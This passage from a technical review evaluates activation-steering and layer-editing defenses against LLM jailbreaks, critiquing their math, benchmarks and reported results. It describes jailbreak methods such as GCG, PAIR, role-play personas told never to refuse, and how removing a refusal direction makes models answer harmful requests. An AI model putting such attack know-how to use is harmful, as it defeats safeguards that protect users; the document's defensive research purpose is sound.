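Both papers promote a competing method, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own defense. The training prompts also differed from the original ones. Still, a loss on all five models makes it unlikely that LED generally has almost no side effects. The other complaint in *DELMAN*, that LED generalizes poorly to requests from other collections, has less support. In the *EVA* figures for Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests from one unfamiliar collection, but success rates for the other eleven combinations of attack and collection ranged from 3% to 11%.

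### Activation Boundary Defense

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) limits the size of hidden-state entries in a few layers while the model runs, without changing the weights. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, based it on a study of 32,507 prompts in Vicuna 7B. They projected the hidden state of each prompt's last token onto two dimensions. Plain harmful prompts formed a cluster, and most jailbreak prompts fell outside it, starting in the low layers. The researchers call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary and propose that the model detects harm reliably only inside it.

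To test this, they pushed the hidden states of harmful prompts in random directions and counted refusals. Vicuna refused over 99% of the prompts before the push. At layer 0, refusals dropped sharply at distances between 10 and 20, and deeper layers needed a larger push. This shows that refusal is fragile but is only modest evidence for a boundary. A large random push can disrupt any behavior, and hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so deeper layers should tolerate a larger push anyway.

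The LED paper reached a different conclusion about where jailbreaks act. When it compared 50 jailbreak prompts with their plain harmful versions, the hidden states stayed fairly similar through the middle layers and diverged only in the late layers. Gao and colleagues attribute such disagreements to small samples and show that some earlier patterns disappear with more prompts. But the LED paper measured similarity, while Gao and colleagues measured position in a two-dimensional projection, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

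ABD replaces an entry x of the hidden state with

x′ = α · tanh(β · (x − μ)) + μ

Here μ is the average entry at that layer, which Gao and colleagues computed from 400 harmful prompts. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so x′ always stays within α of μ. (In the earlier equations, α was the steering strength.) A third setting, k, is the fraction of entries that the penalty changes.

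Suppose μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5. An entry of 0.2 becomes 0.199, while an entry of 6 becomes 1.99. The function is meant to shrink extreme entries and leave ordinary ones nearly unchanged. But near the average, it multiplies an entry's distance from μ by αβ, so ordinary entries stay nearly unchanged only if αβ is close to 1. The search for settings starts from α = 1 and β = 0.5, which would turn 0.2 into 0.1.

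The formula also contains no refusal direction. It pulls entries toward one number regardless of the prompt, so any refusal must come from the model's own safety training once the extreme entries are gone. Gao and colleagues report that with ABD, all the jailbreak states they tested fell inside a ball drawn around the harmful cluster, up from less than 40% before. Shrinking the entries could have this effect on many kinds of prompts, so whether the model refuses is better evidence.

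### How ABD chooses its layers

Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses earlier trials to decide which settings to try next, selects the layers along with α, β and k for each. It maximizes

J = w · DSR + (1 − w) · (1 − edited layers / all layers)

The search measures DSR on harmful requests with a GCG suffix attached, and w is 0.8. In a 32-layer model, adding a layer lowers the second term of J by 0.2/32, so the search should add it only if the DSR rises by at least about 0.8 percentage points. J does not measure the answers to harmless prompts, so during the search they are protected only by keeping the number of layers small.

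The main layers the search selected were 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B, 2 and 12 in Llama 2 7B, and 5 and 14 in a small 24-layer Qwen model. Gao and colleagues take this to confirm that low and middle layers are the most vulnerable. However, the search started with layers 2 and 12 switched on, and in Llama 2 it ended with the same two. In the larger Vicuna 13B, it selected nine of 40 layers, including 26 and 29. The selection is therefore weak evidence about where jailbreaks act, although the selected layers may still be good places to apply the defense.

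### ABD's results

The abstract reports an average DSR of over 98%, which fits Llama 2 but not Vicuna. On 50 AdvBench requests, Llama 2 with ABD stopped every GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception attack and 92% of PAIR attacks. It was already stopping between 50% and 98% of each without a defense. Vicuna 7B improved much more but ended lower:

| Attack on Vicuna 7B | DSR without defense | DSR with ABD |
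|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% |

The average over these four attacks is 69.5%. ABD did best against GCG, the kind of attack used in the search. In a larger test on Vicuna with about 520 requests, it stopped over 91% of attacks of every type except AutoDAN, of which it stopped only 20.77%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ABD works less well on models with weak safety training, which makes sense if it relies on the model's own refusals.

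An attack counted as stopped if the answer contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An apology followed by harmful instructions would therefore count as a success for the defense, and an incoherent answer with none of these phrases would count as a failure.

ABD seems to do little damage on harmless requests. Vicuna's average Just-Eval score barely changed, going from 3.28 to 3.33. Intention Analysis, a prompting defense that has the model state the user's intention before answering, stopped every attack on Vicuna in the 50-request test but lowered the Just-Eval score to 2.69. SafeDecoding is a stronger competitor, as it stopped at least 78% of attempts with each attack and scored 3.25.

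### Bypassing susceptible layers

A more drastic option is to skip a layer altogether. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, score every layer for each prompt and skip those where the prompt looks most like a jailbreak. Preparation takes three steps:

1. Run labeled jailbreak and harmless prompts through the model and store the hidden states at each layer. For one layer, this gives a three-way table of numbers, indexed by prompt, token position and hidden-state dimension.
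2. Approximate each table as the sum of 20 simple patterns, using a technique called CP decomposition. Each pattern is the product of three lists of numbers, one for the prompts, one for the positions and one for the dimensions.
3. Train a small classifier for each layer to tell the two kinds of prompts apart from their values on these patterns.

For a new prompt, the system projects the features x from a layer onto the stored patterns W and calculates a jailbreak probability:

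z = Wᵀx

p = σ(w · z + b)

The vector w and the number b come from training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If p exceeds 0.7, the system bypasses the layer, so the layer's update no longer reaches the rest of the model. A variant bypasses only the attention part. Each layer has its own gate, but bypassing a layer only removes computation and adds nothing that favors refusal.

Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, a version whose refusals had been deliberately removed, so that the model's own refusals would not be mistaken for an effect of the bypass. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 failed to produce a harmful answer, and 6 of 100 harmless prompts got a disrupted one. Bypassing only attention stopped fewer jailbreaks (61) and disrupted more harmless answers (8).

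The published count of 78 successes combines harmless answers with truncated, repetitive and incoherent text, so it is not a count of refusals. This is a fair way to score the experiment because the stated goal was to stop harmful answers, but a user would notice the difference between these outputs. There is also no count for the same model without the bypass, so some of the 78 prompts might have failed to produce a harmful answer anyway.

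Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through used role play or an invented persona. They told the model never to refuse, or made it answer under a new name, and repeated such instructions throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that the repetition keeps the instructions effective despite the loss of a few layers. Other attacks may have spread their influence across layers, so that few crossed the threshold. Some of the 22 kept the jailbreak's framing but produced no explicitly harmful content. The test contained no GCG or PAIR attacks, and its prompts came from the same collection as the training set's jailbreaks.

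Kadali and Papalexakis acknowledge that a high score does not show that the layer causes the harmful answer. A more specific concern is that bypassing layers in an ordinary safety-trained model could remove layers needed for refusal and make some jailbreaks more successful. Removing layers in the LED probe made safety-trained models answer harmful requests. The 78% figure may not carry over to such models because it comes from an abliterated model, which has almost no refusals left to lose.

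### Preparation, harmless prompts and switching off

| Defense | Needed in advance | Effect on harmless prompts | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | Harmful prompts with safe answers, jailbreak prompts and a training run | Mistral's MT-Bench score fell by 0.18 in the original tests and 0.84 in *EVA* | Load the original weights |
| ABD | Harmful prompts, a GCG suffix and a search for settings | Vicuna's Just-Eval score rose by 0.05 | Stop applying the penalty |
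| Layer bypass | Labeled jailbreak and harmless prompts, and a classifier for each layer | 6 of 100 answers disrupted | Stop skipping layers |

The three defenses' effects on harmless prompts can't be compared because they were tested on different models with different measures. None of the tests used a collection such as XSTest or OR-Bench, so they provide little evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous. This gap matters less for the bypass, which learns from harmless examples, than for LED and ABD, which use only harmful and jailbreak prompts in preparation. Neither LED's training loss nor ABD's search will reflect any over-refusal their settings cause.

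An operator can turn ABD or the bypass off for a single request. To do the same with LED, the operator would have to keep a second copy of the model and send some requests to it. The operator can also make the bypass more cautious or more permissive by changing its threshold, without retraining. ABD does not test the prompt, so an operator who wants to leave harmless requests unaffected needs another way to recognize them.

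## Shifting a sparse set of hidden-state dimensions

LED and ABD limit an edit to a few layers. Jailbreak Antidote (Shen et al., ICLR 2025) also limits it to a few entries of each hidden state. Shen and colleagues claim that changing about 5% of the entries protects a model as well as changing all of them, because information about safety is concentrated in a small share of the dimensions. There is fairly good evidence that the edit works, but much weaker evidence for their explanation.

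### Finding the safety direction

The method needs a set of harmless prompts and a set of harmful ones, with no jailbreaks in either. It has four steps:

1. Run the prompts through the model and store the hidden state of the last token at each chosen layer.
2. For each layer, find the direction along which these states vary most. This is the first principal component, and the technique for finding it is principal component analysis (PCA).
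3. Keep the k% of its entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
4. For every new prompt, add the result, multiplied by the steering strength, to the last token's hidden state at each of those layers.

In symbols, the edit is

h′ = h + α (d ⊙ m)

where d is the principal component and m is the sparse mask, which has a 1 for each entry to keep and a 0 for each of the others. The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Shen and colleagues call d the safety direction, although it points from harmless prompts toward harmful ones. Adding it makes a prompt look more harmful to the later layers, and a safety-trained model then tends to refuse.

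PCA is a slightly odd choice here because it ignores the labels. It pools all the prompts and finds the direction with the largest variance, whatever the cause. If there are equally many harmful and harmless prompts, the variance along a direction u of length 1 is

variance along u = average variance within the two groups + (u · δ)² / 4

where δ is the difference between the group means, the vector that Arditi and colleagues used. Suppose the means are 6 apart and the variance within each group is 1 along that line. The total is 1 + 36/4 = 10. If the states also vary with the length of the prompt, with a variance of 16 along some other direction, the first principal component will mostly reflect length, and adding it to a hidden state will do little for safety. A difference in means would avoid this problem as long as the two groups had similar lengths on average.

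This is probably a minor concern in the deeper layers. Shen and colleagues found that a negative α made the model less safe than it was with no edit, so the direction influences refusal both ways. The concern is greater in the early layers. In their plots of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless prompts overlap at layer 4, while jailbreaks made with PAIR and GCG form separate clusters. Harmfulness is therefore unlikely to be what varies most at that depth. The harmful and harmless prompts separate only in later layers, with the jailbreaks between them. Shen and colleagues take this to mean that an attack moves the hidden state part of the way toward the harmless group, and that an edit can move it back.

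PCA also does not determine the sign of the direction. If d is a principal component, so is −d, and a program may return either. With the wrong sign, a positive α would weaken the model's safety, and if the signs differed between layers, the edits would partly cancel. The published equations do not include a step for choosing the sign, but code by the paper's first author does. panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024) checks, within small groups of labeled prompts, whether the prompt with the target label tends to have the highest or the lowest value along the component, and sets the sign to match. The same module offers the difference in means as an alternative to PCA.

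### An example with ten dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only ten entries and the first principal component at some layer is

d = (0.1, −0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 0, −0.2, 0.1)

With k = 20%, the mask keeps the two largest entries by absolute value, −0.4 and 0.8. With α = 5, the edit adds −2 to the second entry of the hidden state and 4 to the fifth:

- before: (1, **3**, −2, 0, **1**, 2, 0, 1, −1, 4)
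- after: (1, **1**, −2, 0, **5**, 2, 0, 1, −1, 4)

The hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so k = 5% keeps about 205 of them. Each layer has its own direction and mask, so the 205 dimensions can differ between layers.

The edit is sparse only at the point where it is made, because the next layer's update can change any of the other 3,891 entries. A sparse edit can therefore have a large effect on the rest of the model, so its effect on responses to harmless requests needs to be tested.

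### The mask also shortens the vector

A principal component has length 1. In the example, the two entries the mask keeps have squares of 0.64 and 0.16, so the masked vector has a length of √0.80, or about 0.89. It also points in a slightly different direction from d. With α = 5, the full vector would move the hidden state 5 units along d, while the masked vector moves it only 4 units.

The loss is small here because one entry dominates. It would be much larger for a vector of 4,096 entries that follow a bell curve, with many small values and few large ones:

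| Entries kept | Number of entries | Length after masking | Movement along d for α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest 5% | 205 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Largest 0.5% | 20 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Random 5% | 205 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

A real safety direction may have more very large entries than a bell curve would give, in which case the largest 5% would keep more of the length. But masking still shortens the vector, and the edit equation does not rescale it, so the same α shifts the hidden state less at k = 5% than at k = 100%.

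Two statements in the paper seem to conflict. Shen and colleagues first plot win rate against DSR for Llama 3.1 8B, with one curve for each k and one point for each α, and conclude that k = 5% performs almost identically to k = 100%. Later, in an ablation, which varies one part of a method at a time, they plot both scores against α for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. The win rate drops sharply at k = 100%, and they conclude that editing every entry damages the model's answers.

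The different lengths could explain both findings. At equal α, the full vector shifts the hidden state further, so it should do more damage and cause more refusals. Comparing win rates at equal DSR largely removes this difference, so the first plot is the fairer test. In that plot, the sparse edit did about as well as the full one for that model.

Shen and colleagues made similar trade-off plots for other models and report a better balance at k = 1% or 5% than at larger values, which is some evidence for sparsity. However, the published ranges of α vary by model but not by k, so the curves for large k probably include fewer gentle edits.

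The same problem affects small values of k. Shen and colleagues found that k = 0.5% gave no meaningful protection, which they attributed to changing too few entries. As a sensible control, they also tried masks that keep random entries, which did worse than masks that keep the largest ones in the vast majority of cases. But in the bell-curve calculation, a random 5% and the largest 0.5% both leave a vector of length 0.22, so both edits may have failed mostly because they were too weak. Rescaling every masked vector to the same length before comparing them would test this.

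### Is refusal concentrated in a few dimensions?

Shen and colleagues base their claim about sparsity partly on box plots of the entries of d, which show long tails for every model they include. The tails are weak evidence that d is concentrated in a few dimensions, because a standard box plot of 4,096 values from a normal distribution would also show about 29 outliers.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured this more precisely in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, using four open-weight models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They computed the refusal direction as a difference in means and removed it so that the models would answer harmful requests. They also tested sparse versions of the direction, keeping the fewest entries that held a given share of its squared length. Entries holding 95% of the squared length preserved over 90% of the effect,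 and in some models they worked slightly better than the full direction. With around 10% of the entries, at most half of the effect remained.

The largest 51% to 54% of entries in the refusal directions held 95% of the squared length. Siu and colleagues regard this as evidence that refusal is concentrated in certain dimensions, but these directions are barely more concentrated than a random vector with normally distributed entries, in which the largest 55% or so would hold the same share.

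As a control, they also rotated the refusal direction at random before masking it. The attack success rate fell to between 0.6% and 11.2% of its level with full steering, compared with about 97% to 101% without the rotation. The control is not decisive, because they did not rotate the hidden states along with the direction. A rotated direction is in effect a random one, and removing it would probably leave refusal intact with or without a mask.

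A difference between the two edits could explain why the attack loses half of its effect at 10% of the entries while Jailbreak Antidote succeeds at 5%. A defender who adds a vector can raise α to make up for the length that the mask removes. An attacker who removes a direction has no α to raise, because the hidden state determines how much can be subtracted. The masks also work differently. As Siu and colleagues write their formula, the mask limits which entries count when measuring how far a state extends along the direction, and the subtraction then changes all the entries.

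Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, come closer to Shen and colleagues' figure. In three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they set 85% to 96% of a refusal vector's entries to zero and kept most of its effect. They drew on experiments that trace which parts of the model carry the effect of steering, whereas Shen and colleagues used only the size of the entries. Vectors from different training methods also shared a small set of important dimensions, which is better evidence of concentration than a long-tailed distribution.

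Another of their results suggests a different reason why a heavily masked vector can work. They compared refusal vectors from three methods at the same layer and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the vectors acted through largely the same connections inside the model. Refusal may therefore be easy to trigger from many directions. If vectors that differ this much can all control refusal, a vector with most of its entries missing might too. Its cosine similarity to the original equals the fraction of its length that remains, which is 0.53 in the bell-curve case and so higher than any of those similarities. A defender's sparse edit can work under either explanation, but if refusal is easy to trigger, there is less reason to expect the chosen 5% of dimensions to be separate from those that matter for harmless requests.

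Siu and colleagues found a large difference in side effects between two edits in one of their four models. Removing the refusal direction from the output of every attention and MLP block before the chosen layer lowered Phi-4-mini's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22.4 points. Editing only a selected 38% of these blocks and using the mask lowered it by 2.0 points. The losses in the other three models were small either way. Since the second edit involved fewer blocks as well as fewer dimensions, the improvement can't be attributed to the mask alone.

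### Results on nine models

Shen and colleagues' main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and ten attacks. Five were popular role-play prompts from a website that collected jailbreaks. Two rewrote the request in the past or future tense, and the others were GCG, PAIR and a random search for effective prompts. The defense changed 5% of the entries throughout.

The six rival defenses all work on the prompt. In-context learning adds examples of safe behavior, and Self-Reminder adds a reminder of the safety rules. Paraphrase rewrites the prompt, while a perplexity filter blocks prompts with very improbable text. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, and SemanticSmoothLLM does the same with copies that keep its meaning.

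The table gives the average DSR over the ten attacks, with the win rate on AlpacaEval against the undefended model in brackets.

| Model | No defense | Jailbreak Antidote | Best rival by DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.2% | 71.8% (52.0%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, 74.5% (31.8%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2% | 79.6% (52.2%) | Paraphrase, 75.5% (36.4%) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 29.2% | 71.8% (52.0%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, 74.5% (31.8%) |
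| Qwen2 7B | 55.3% | 95.5% (51.6%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, 81.9% (32.7%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% | 99.4% (53.0%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, 88.1% (31.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 78.0% (51.9%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, 86.6% (26.6%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.5% | 78.1% (47.4%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, 79.4% (33.9%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.4% | 100% (53.5%) | SmoothLLM, 88.2% (35.1%) |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7% | 93.9% (52.8%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, 72.3% (30.4%) |

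Jailbreak Antidote had the highest DSR on five of the nine models, and SemanticSmoothLLM had the highest on the other four. The defenses differed more in win rate. The other defenses with a high DSR made the answers much worse, while Jailbreak Antidote mostly preserved their quality and added almost no running time. Its win rate fell below 50% only on Gemma 2 9B.

The win rates above 50% probably don't mean the edit improves answers. A perplexity filter passes ordinary prompts through unchanged, so its true win rate should be 50% or slightly lower, yet its scores range from 47.2% to 52.2%. Differences of about two points could easily be noise.

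Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because they have more capacity to represent safety, but their results give this little support. The edit raised the DSR by 30.5 points in Llama 3 8B and by 14.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size. Qwen2 7B ended with a slightly higher DSR than Qwen2 72B, which is about ten times as large.

They also compared the edit with extra safety training. A version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist jailbreaks reached a DSR of 77.0% without the edit and 99.6% with it. The ordinary model with the edit reached 99.4%. Combining the two methods helped more clearly in Gemma 2 9B, where fine-tuning alone gave 64.2%, the edit alone 78.1% and both together 83.6%.

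None of the six defenses compared with Jailbreak Antidote edits hidden states, so the main comparison doesn't show whether it is better than ordinary difference-in-means steering. Later papers that use Jailbreak Antidote as a baseline for other activation edits have reported lower scores for it.

### Scoring, tuning and two nearly identical rows

A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak. The judge's instructions reserve a 10 for answers that fully violate the guidelines and deal comprehensively with the request, so an answer rated 8 would count as a success for the defense even if it contained a good deal of harmful content. This rule also lowers the measured jailbreak rates of the undefended models, so it doesn't automatically inflate the improvement. But some of the improvement could come from answers that became vaguer or less complete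 without becoming refusals.

The judge was Llama 3 70B, one of the nine models, so the model with the perfect score graded its own answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models are unreliable for measuring resistance to attacks, partly because each model writes in its own style and attacks distort the output. Steering can also change a model's style, so a judge that works well on ordinary answers may be less accurate on edited ones.

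Testing on only 100 requests also limits the precision of the results. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends treating each prompt as a trial that succeeds or fails and computing a confidence interval from the count. If a defense stops 78 of 100 attempts with one attack, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 86%. The averages in the table are more precise because they cover ten attacks, but they are less precise than averages over 1,000 independent trials because every attack uses the same 100 requests. The 30-point gain for Llama 3 8B is far too large to be chance, but the 1.3-point gap between Jailbreak Antidote and SemanticSmoothLLM on Gemma 2 9B is too small to show which defense is better.

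Tuning is a more serious concern. Shen and colleagues chose α separately for each model by finding the values at which the text turned incoherent and then trying 20 values within those bounds. The upper bound was 0.5 for Llama 3 70B and 16 for Gemma 2 9B. They do not describe a separate set of prompts for choosing among the 20. If they chose the α with the best balance on the same requests and instructions that appear in the table, the scores are somewhat optimistic. The other defenses did not have this advantage because they ran with their original settings.

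Without a gate, one value of α has to suit every prompt, and an example from the paper shows how much that value matters. The harmful request is for an anonymous letter attacking a colleague's biracial marriage, and the jailbreak rephrases it as a question about how people wrote such letters in the past. With no edit, the model refused the plain request but answered the question about the past. At α = 0.14, it still offered historical background. At 0.28, it refused the question but would still write a letter congratulating the colleague on the marriage. At 0.51, it refused to write the congratulations too.

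There is better evidence that the direction generalizes. Shen and colleagues computed it from prompts outside JailbreakBench and checked that the two sets had little wording in common. Those prompts included no jailbreaks, so the direction was not fitted to any of the ten attacks. The main test used attack prompts that had already succeeded in earlier studies, so it involved no attacker who could respond to the defense. A smaller test on three models did include such an attacker.

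The rows for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen1.5 7B are almost identical. Each row gives a DSR and a win rate for the undefended model and for each of the seven defenses, 16 numbers in all. In the version published in the conference proceedings, 15 of the 16 match exactly, and the perplexity filter's win rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points (50.7% and 50.8%). A second table, which corrects the win rates for answer length, repeats the same eight DSRs for both models. Two models of different sizes from different companies are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so a copying error seems the most likely explanation. Until someone corrects it, the table is best read as results for eight models, because readers can't tell which of the two models the duplicated row describes.

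## Choosing the edit with sparse autoencoder features

Jailbreak Antidote's mask keeps or drops individual entries of the hidden state, which can isolate refusal only if each entry stands for a single concept. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that they do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that nothing in a transformer's design makes the individual entries of its hidden state special. In principle, someone could rotate all the hidden states, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and get a model that behaves identically but has different entries.

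Elhage and colleagues also propose that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, it kept two and ignored the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because one active concept looks like slight activity in its neighbors. They caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

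Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the model uses the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for three concepts. The state (−1, 1.74) contains only the second concept, at strength 2, although both entries are non-zero. Raising the first entry to strengthen the first concept would also move the state away from the directions of the other two concepts.

### Encoding and decoding

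A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover such directions from a model's hidden states, usually at one layer, without labels for the concepts. It has two parts:

z = σ(Eh + a)  (encoding)

ĥ = Dz + b  (decoding)

Here h is the hidden state, z is a much longer vector whose entries are the features, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants a and b. The function σ sets small values to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so decoding adds up the directions of the active features. In the example, an encoder that measures how far the state extends along each direction gets about −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves (0, 2, 0), which decodes back to (−1, 1.74).

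The training loss, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it, is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of non-zero features)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards sparsity, and λ sets the balance between them. Instead of using a sparsity term, some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

Neither term rewards features that match human concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, lists several known problems with SAEs. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and retraining with a different random seed can produce different features.

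### Turning up one refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, made an early attempt to use these features for defense. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3-mini, then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. The researchers raised the activations of candidates from this group on 250 test questions and chose feature 22373, which increased refusals most consistently.

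Their edit, called clamping, sets a feature to a fixed value c at every token. They also add back the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the edit simplifies to

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

where zᵢ is the feature's original value and dᵢ is its column of D. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering along one direction, with less strength when the feature is already active.

| Phi-3-mini | No edit | Safety system prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
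|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ASR of Crescendo | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

WildGuard is a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, many of which use role play or invented scenarios. Crescendo is an attack that starts with innocent questions and works toward a harmful one in up to ten turns. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, did slightly better against Crescendo than either clamp value and left the knowledge and mathematics scores almost unchanged.

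O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the knowledge and mathematics tests, so refusals do not explain its lower scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the model was strongly biased toward answer C. They then clamped an unrelated feature that made the model write about Western philosophy, and test scores fell by at least as much. With this feature raised, the model wrote that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strongly raising a single feature, whatever it represents.

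Gentler edits worked against GCG. Clamping two refusal features at 5 reduced its ASR from 53.8% to 8.0%, while MMLU fell only to 64.2%. However, the researchers had optimized the GCG suffixes against the unedited model. PAIR was harder to stop. It still succeeded 82.0% of the time with feature 22373 clamped at 6, and it took a clamp of 12 to reduce that to 10.0%.

Part of the problem may be how researchers choose features. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, found that SAEs did worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results on AxBench by choosing features whose activity matched the topic labels on Stack Exchange posts, but prompting the model to discuss the topic still worked better. They tested topics such as baseball, so this is only indirect evidence about refusal.

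### How CC-Delta chooses its features

Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta) also uses labeled data, but it looks for what a jailbreak changes instead of what a refusal contains. Assogba and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a group from Apple and ETH Zurich, compare the same harmful words with and without a jailbreak wrapped around them:

1. Take a harmful request and a jailbreak that contains it word for word, and find the tokens of the request in both.
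2. Encode the hidden states of those tokens with an existing SAE. Average each feature over the tokens, and subtract the average inside the jailbreak from the average in the plain request.
3. Repeat this for many pairs, and discard features that change in more than 95% of them. Such changes probably reflect formatting that the jailbreaks share.
4. Test whether each remaining feature tends to change in one direction, and correct for the number of tests.
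5. Rank the features that pass by the size and consistency of the change, and keep the top n.

Step 4 uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the non-zero differences by absolute size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones. If five pairs give differences of 3, 5, −1, 4 and 2, the positive ranks add up to 14 and the negative ones to 1. A split at least this lopsided in the positive direction would occur by chance 2 times in 32, or about 6%, so this result would not meet the usual 5% threshold.

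Some of the SAEs have about 131,000 features, and the method tests each one for an increase and for a decrease. With around 262,000 tests, a plain 5% threshold could let through about 13,000 false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sets a stricter threshold, designed so that false positives make up at most 5% of the passing features on average.

The ranking score for a feature is

R = |median difference| / (standard deviation of the differences + ε)

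where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a median change of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores about 2, while one with a median change of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 scores only 0.5. The score therefore favors a reliable change over a large but erratic one.

Comparing identical words removes much of the difference in topic and length between a short request and a long jailbreak. But it misses any part of the wrapper that comes after the request, such as a GCG suffix, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The method also can't use attacks that rewrite the request, because there are no identical words to compare.

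### Why the edit is a single dense vector

Let Δ be the average difference for every feature, and let the mask m keep only the n chosen features. CC-Delta shifts the features of a new prompt by

z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ)

Since Δ is the plain average minus the jailbreak average, a positive α moves the chosen features toward their values in the plain request. The system then decodes z′ and adds back the reconstruction error, h − (Dz + b):

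h′ = D(z + α(m ⊙ Δ)) + b + h − (Dz + b)

h′ = h + αD(m ⊙ Δ)

The terms that depend on the SAE's encoding of the current prompt cancel, leaving the ordinary steering equation with v = D(m ⊙ Δ). A defender can compute v once and then run the model without the SAE, which saves most of the computation. Assogba and colleagues compared the two versions in four models and found that rounding error made the hidden states differ by less than 0.002%.

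The derivation also shows that "sparse" here means that the mask limits which features contribute to v. Each feature's direction usually has non-zero values in nearly every dimension, so choosing one feature out of 131,000 in Llama 3.1 8B could still change all 4,096 entries of the hidden state. Jailbreak Antidote's mask instead limits which entries change. CC-Delta uses sparsity to choose v, which is then the same for every prompt.

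Without the mask, v would be DΔ, the difference between the average reconstructed hidden states of the same words in the two settings. If the SAE reconstructed perfectly, DΔ would equal the dense difference in means for those tokens, and any advantage of the masked v over it would have to come from discarding the less reliable parts of that difference.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B supports this account. Removing either the token matching or the statistical filter worsened the balance of safety and utility, and removing both made the model safe but nearly useless. Token matching did not help dense steering. When the researchers computed an ordinary difference in means from only the matched tokens, raising the steering strength no longer improved safety.

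The chosen features are hard to interpret. The top one in Llama activates on text about freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others in the top 25 have descriptions such as music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. All 25 were weaker inside the jailbreaks than in the plain requests, and only six were active in the jailbreaks at all. This suggests that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing features that the plain request would activate.

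### Safety at a fixed loss of utility

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models, using twelve fixed attacks and 808 harmful requests, half of which were held out. Six of the attacks wrap the request in a template, such as an unethical persona or a fake developer mode. The other six rewrite it, five by using styles of persuasion and one by splitting up sensitive words. Utility is the average of the scores for MMLU, text fluency, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

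The main dense alternative is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which here adds the difference in activations between plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, averaged over all their tokens. The two trained defenses change the model's weights. Circuit breakers train the model to move its hidden states for harmful content far from their original direction. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the hidden states during training and teaches the model to answer safely despite the disturbance.

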